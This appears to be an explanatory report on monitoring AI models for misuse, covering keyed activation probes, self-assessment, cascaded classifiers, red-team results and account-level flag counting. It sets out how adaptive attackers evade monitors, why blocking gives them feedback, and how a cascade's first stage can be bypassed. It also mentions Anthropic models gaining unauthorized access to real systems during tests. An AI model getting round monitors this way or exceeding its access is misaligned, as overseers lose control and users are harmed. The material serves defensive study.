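Adaptive attackers evaded every monitor that lacked a key at least 79% of the time, and the key more than halved that rate. The guard models are an imperfect comparison because they differ from the keyed monitor in many ways and missed nearly all misuse even when the attacker wasn't trying to evade them. An attacker could also download the exact guard model and practice on it, which would make the attack stronger than the one tested.

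The unkeyed probe is a more informative comparison because Aremu and colleagues trained it on the same data and model layers as the keyed monitor, so the secret direction is the main difference. Practicing on a homemade probe raised the attacker's success from 75% to 93%, while practicing on a monitor with the wrong key brought no such gain. The comparison is imperfect because only the keyed monitor involved retraining the model.

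In the table, the keyed monitor missed 68% of harmful responses when the attacker ignored it, but only 37% when the attacker prepared for it. Aremu and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatched keys, but that would explain only why preparing didn't help, not why it hurt. The two figures may come from different sets of prompts. A sensible attacker would use whichever attack worked better against each monitor. The keyed monitor would then miss 68% of harmful responses and the others 88% to 93%, so the key reduced misses by much less than half.

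The researchers also tried a stronger attacker, who had to evade four monitors with different keys at once. Of 1,000 candidate attacks, 16 evaded all four, and six of those 16 (38%) also evaded a fifth monitor with a new key. That rate is about the same as with one key, although 16 attacks are too few for a precise estimate. Aremu and colleagues believe some responses produce only a weak signal under any key.

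Randomizing which features a monitor checks would do little to protect a short, readable list if an attacker can avoid every feature on it. A company could use a secret key to choose six of its twelve features each day, which allows 924 combinations, but an attacker who could avoid all twelve would evade every combination. Randomization helps when an attacker can't evade all the possible detectors at once.

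### What a keyed monitor can explain

Activation Watermarking is not an interpretable monitor, because a random direction has no meaning a person can read. It can still indicate which policy a response violated if the company gives each policy its own direction. The signals rarely interfere, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

Aremu and colleagues tested this by training a model to memorize a secret about each of 20 invented people. When the model disclosed a secret, the monitor identified the right person 80% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Each person's detector caught about 80% of disclosures, with one false alarm per 10,000 harmless requests. Running all 20 detectors at once could make the combined false-alarm rate up to 20 times higher. The researchers did not run this test on broad kinds of harm, such as help with fraud,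 which are probably harder to recognize than a memorized secret.

A reviewer would therefore get the name of a policy but no list of facts to check, which is about as much as Anthropic gives developers. An auditor with the key could recompute the score, but could not judge from it whether the flag was reasonable.

The adaptive tests used a model with 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models. The retraining slightly lowered its scores on most of seven standard tests, with the largest drop, 2.2 percentage points, on a coding test. Replacing a leaked key requires retraining the model, which took about four hours on one GPU for this model and would take much more computing for a large one.

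The most restrictive assumption is that attackers get no feedback. If the monitor blocks responses, attackers can see whether the real key flagged each attempt, and Aremu and colleagues make no claims about that case. The key is therefore best suited to a monitor that silently flags conversations for later review. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring could become opaque surveillance without clear disclosure. A company could publish its policies, state that it monitors for violations, and give a reason when it closes an account. It would need to hide only individual flags while it investigates. That is less than Anthropic tried to hide in June 2026, because the answers users receive would stay the same.

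## Whether larger monitors or layers of monitors hold up better

Keeping a small monitor secret doesn't help it recognize misuse. A large language model might recognize misuse better, because it can follow a conversation however an attacker words it. Some researchers would use one instead of a short list of features, while others would keep the small monitor as part of a larger system. Large models catch more ordinary misuse than small monitors do, but attackers who try to evade them often succeed. Adding layers can help, depending on how the layers connect and whether they make the same mistakes.

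### The case for size

The BELLS benchmark, which the French AI safety organization CeSIA ran in early 2025, compared specialized detectors with general models not trained for the task, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. CeSIA simply asked the general models whether each prompt was harmful or benign, and they scored higher than the specialized detectors. Two of the detectors caught none of the plainly worded requests in some highly dangerous categories. Some also flagged any question written in the style of a known jailbreak, even one asking for a hot chocolate recipe, apparently because they had learned what attacks tend to look like but not how to recognize harm.

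BELLS is limited evidence about the effect of size because the detectors and the general models also differed in purpose. For example, one detector, Prompt Guard, is designed to detect jailbreaks, not harmful topics. The benchmark also had only 330 plainly worded harmless prompts, so one wrong flag would change the false-positive rate by 0.3 percentage points. That is too coarse to show whether a monitor would work where misuse is rare.

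Anthropic's *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence. In the system it describes, a short instruction added after Claude answers a user asks Claude to judge the conversation. Claude then records whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence reason.

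At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they don't count misuse that both models missed. For example, if the stronger classifier caught 80 of 100 harmful conversations and Claude flagged 78% of those, Claude would catch about 62 of the 100, plus any that only it flagged.

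According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), Anthropic tried self-assessment on models of four sizes. At the same 1% false-positive rate, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. Because the method stayed the same, this comparison isolates the effect of size much better than BELLS does. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, the catch rate for the missing category barely fell. With a readable monitor, someone would have had to write new rules to cover that category.

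Self-assessment also weakens two of the arguments for small monitors. It adds less than 2% to the computing needed for a reply, according to 凤凰网, because Claude has just processed the conversation. And it gives reviewers a reason for each flag, though that reason is less useful than a readable rule because nobody can check whether it produced the verdict.

### Large monitors under attack

None of these results shows how well a large monitor holds up against attackers who know how it works. In one Anthropic test, self-assessment blocked attacks as they happened, but 凤凰网 reports that this reduced the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Because blocks help attackers refine their attempts, Anthropic runs self-assessment silently. Even a very capable monitor seems to depend on hiding its verdicts.

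In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026), a software developer raises another problem with self-assessment. A model that a jailbreak has just persuaded to help may not be a reliable judge of the conversation. A small separate monitor understands less, but the jailbreak hasn't already worked on it. The BELLS researchers found some evidence that a model can cooperate with a request and still recognize it as harmful. Claude 3.7's behavior conflicted with its own classification on about 30% of prompts, often because it answered a question it had classified as harmful. But they asked for the classification separately, whereas a model assessing its own conversation still sees the attacker's messages. Self-assessment has nevertheless found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

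Other large monitors have done poorly too. The 8-billion-parameter guard models in the watermarking experiment missed at least 79% of harmful responses, with or without an adaptive attacker. Kramár and colleagues tested three sizes of Gemini as monitors for cyber misuse, alongside their probes. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each harmful request as part of a story, only once and without feedback from the monitors, and used another model to check that the answer was still harmful. The table lists the Gemini models from largest to smallest.

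| Monitor | Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | Plain attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 16% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 9% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 26% | 11% | 42% |
| Main probe | 7% | 9% | 42% |
| Same probe, scores combined differently | 13% | 8% | 23% |

Flash did better than the smaller Flash Lite in every column, but the larger Pro missed more attacks than Flash. Pro flagged less overall, and because it gave only a yes or no, the researchers couldn't adjust its threshold. The second version of the probe did about as well as Flash. These models date from 2025, and a current model would probably miss fewer attacks. But the attacker in this test made only one attempt at each request and knew nothing about the monitors.

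### How a cascade works

In a cascade, a monitor that uses little compute screens every conversation and passes the suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive monitor, which makes the decision. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the first monitor can tolerate many false positives because it escalates harmless requests that an older system might have refused.

Suppose again that 100 of a million conversations are harmful. The first stage catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The second stage would catch 90 and wrongly flag 1% if it read everything. In the cascade, it reads only the roughly 50,000 conversations that the first stage flagged. The 20 harmful ones that the first stage missed aren't among them, so even a perfect second stage would catch only 80.

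In general, if r₁ is the first stage's catch rate and r₂ is the second stage's catch rate on the harmful conversations it receives, then

cascade's catch rate = r₁ × r₂ ≤ r₁.

In practice, monitors often get the same conversations wrong. Using 90% for r₂, which gives a total of 72, ignores this overlap because it assumes that the two stages make independent errors. The table shows how much the overlap can matter. "Shared" means that the errors overlap as much as possible.

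| Arrangement | Errors | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second stage alone | – | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Cascade | Independent | 72 | 500 | 13% |
| Cascade | Shared | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Either monitor can flag | Independent | 98 | 59,494 | 0.2% |
| Either monitor can flag | Shared | 90 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

The cascade reduces false flags from 9,999 to 500 if the two stages' errors are independent, but it doesn't reduce them at all if the first stage wrongly flags every harmless conversation that the second would. A company that multiplied the two error rates without testing the stages together could underestimate its false flags by a factor of 20.

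Suppose attackers learn the first stage's features and reduce its catch rate from 80% to 10%. The cascade then catches at most 10 of the 100 harmful conversations, however good its second stage is. If both monitors run on every conversation and either can raise a flag, the second still catches 90, but the company has to run the expensive monitor on all its traffic and deal with far more false flags. So if attackers can avoid a readable monitor's features, it is riskiest to use that monitor as the first stage of a cascade.

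A company could reduce this danger by also sending the second stage a random 1% of the conversations that the first stage passed. This would rarely catch a single harmful conversation. But if an account had 500 of them and the second stage caught 90% of what it received, the chance of at least one flag would be

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.9)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

Another option is to screen for something attackers can't easily give up. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI has used a first stage that only checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous subject, such as biology. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can hide their purpose more easily than the subject, though they may be able to disguise the subject too. Such a filter flags many harmless conversations, which is acceptable in a first stage.

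In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes using a similar screen to search about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its own models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude. People can understand these signs, and a model can hardly contact an outside system without leaving an address in the record. The scan found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

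An earlier, narrower search had missed one of those four because it left out a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Anthropic found those transcripts while preparing records for an outside evaluator.

### Two production cascades

Google and Anthropic both published cascade designs in January 2026. In the one by Kramár and colleagues, a probe gives each prompt a score p, and two thresholds decide what happens next:

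- if p ≤ τ₁, the prompt passes;
- if τ₁ < p < τ₂, a language model decides;
- if p ≥ τ₂, the system flags the prompt without asking the language model.

The language model therefore handles only the doubtful cases, much like the checks on PDFrate's "uncertain" files. When the language model handled about 8% of prompts, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone. One version did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of the computing cost. Results got worse when the language model handled more than the optimal share of prompts, so the probe improved accuracy as well as saving money.

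These comparisons depend on the researchers' choice to weight a false flag on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which makes sense when misuse is rare. Many of the differences could also be due to chance, because the uncertainty is large.

Cunningham and colleagues describe four successive designs of Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first, one classifier read the prompt and another read the reply. Red-teamers, people paid to attack the system, could evade each one separately, and some replies looked harmless without the prompt. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the prompt and reply together. It then turned that design into a cascade to use less compute, and finally made a probe the first stage.

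The table shows how often red-teamers found a serious weakness, meaning a way to get detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. An answer counted as detailed if it met at least half as many of the grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer.

| Design | Computing, relative to the oldest | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per million attempts | Real requests refused |
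|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In the first two rows, one classifier that saw the whole exchange did better than two that each saw half, although it also used more computing power. Two layers give little protection if an attacker can get past them one at a time.

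In the final design, a linear probe reads Claude's activations as it writes. In a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a language model, and the system would have refused 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, that is 55,000 escalated and 500 refused. The final score combines both stages:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

The language model can therefore lower a suspicious score but can't simply overrule the probe.

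Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on this design and found no single method that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. That is a strong result for a system whose first stage adds almost no computing, but the number of weaknesses found is too small to rank the designs precisely. If the final design were no better than the two-stage cascade, and red-teamers found weaknesses at random, they would still have found one or none about half the time. Experts outside the paid program also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. The red-teamers worked by submitting queries, so the test doesn't cover attackers who can practice on a copy of the classifiers.

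Cunningham and colleagues also measured whether their monitors made the same mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teaming, the scores of two language-model classifiers correlated more with each other than the probe's scores did with the larger classifier's. Combining the two classifiers helped a little, and combining the larger one with the probe helped much more. All three monitors had learned from largely the same examples, so the benefit probably came from the probe reading activations while the classifiers read text. An interpretable monitor that checked an agent's actions might add another kind of evidence, but Cunningham and colleagues didn't test one.

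### Probes that do more work when needed

A cascade can also consist entirely of probes. Kramár and colleagues cite a 2025 design by Oldfield and colleagues in which the probe's formula is a polynomial, and the system computes more of its terms only when it needs them. In simplified form, the first two stages are

s₁ = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

s₂ = s₁ + Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

where the second sum covers pairs of features. If s₁ is clearly high or low, the system can stop there. If it is close to the threshold, the system adds the pairs, which can show that two features mean more together than separately. Asking for attack code and naming a target, for example, might each be fairly innocent alone.

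The same formula would suit a readable monitor, because twelve features have only 66 pairs and a person could check that many weights. A probe with 4,000 inputs has about 8 million pairs. But the design has the usual weakness of a cascade, which is that an attacker who makes s₁ low enough never faces the second stage.

### Judging accounts and batches of traffic

Companies can also look at many conversations together. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, an honest user with 200 conversations would have about two flagged. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 25,000, so an account with ten flags deserves attention even though each flag alone would mean little.

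Counting flags across an account's conversations can keep a partly evaded monitor useful. If informed attackers reduced its catch rate from 80% to 5%, it would be almost useless on single conversations, but 200 harmful conversations from one account would still produce about ten flags. The approach stops working if attackers get the rate down to 1%, because their accounts are then flagged about as often as everyone else's. It also doesn't help against someone who needs only one answer.

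However, errors within an account usually aren't independent. A security researcher who asks similar questions every day may trigger the same false flag each time, and could easily reach ten flags. A company needs to know what the flags have in common before acting on the count, which is easier when each flag includes the rule that triggered it.

Attackers can also divide their work among many accounts, so a company might look at the total number of flags across all its traffic. If a million conversations normally produce 10,000 flags, chance alone will rarely move the total by more than about 200. A rise to 10,500 would suggest that something had changed, even if no single account stood out. The cause could be a new fraud campaign or the start of a university security course, so someone would have to investigate.

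According to 凤凰网, Anthropic groups its self-assessment flags by organization every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to its safety team. In one case, the company found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer and reported them to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. A nightly check suits misuse on this scale, but it runs too late to stop a user from receiving dangerous instructions.

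Looking for misuse across requests also requires storing them, and Anthropic has agreed not to store any data from some business customers. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company began a public test of a system for these customers in November 2026. The system looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

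### When one fault disables several layers

Layers can fail together for reasons unrelated to attackers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors rated its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging.

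Blocking and logging depended on the same setting here, though they look like separate protections because a company can use its logs to find what the blocking missed. Calculations that multiply the layers' failure rates leave out this kind of fault, and better features or a larger model would not have prevented it.

### What happens after a flag

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn users it suspects of violations, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close their accounts. Attackers whose accounts are closed lose time and perhaps money, but they lose little if they can easily open another.

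People can review only a small share of the traffic. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 500 false flags from the cascade with independent errors would take about 83 hours, and reviewing the 9,999 from the cascade with shared errors would take nearly 1,700. Reviewers who read only flagged conversations also never learn what the monitor misses. According to Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older description of the company's methods, staff decide difficult cases and audit the classifiers.

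A second monitor that uses different evidence may catch conversations the first missed, and the company can use those as training examples. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has improved Anthropic's other classifiers, though their summary gives no figure. Anthropic used what it learned from the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 to strengthen its safeguards, and shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

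Retraining on those examples has the same limit as PDFrate's vaccination, which protected only against the attack its designers had prepared for. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic acknowledged that their effectiveness "may shift dynamically" as attackers and defenders adapt. Responding quickly therefore matters as much as the quality of any one monitor. A readable rule could be useful even if it works for only a few weeks, because a company could write one as soon as it understood a new attack and use it until a larger monitor had been trained to recognize that attack.
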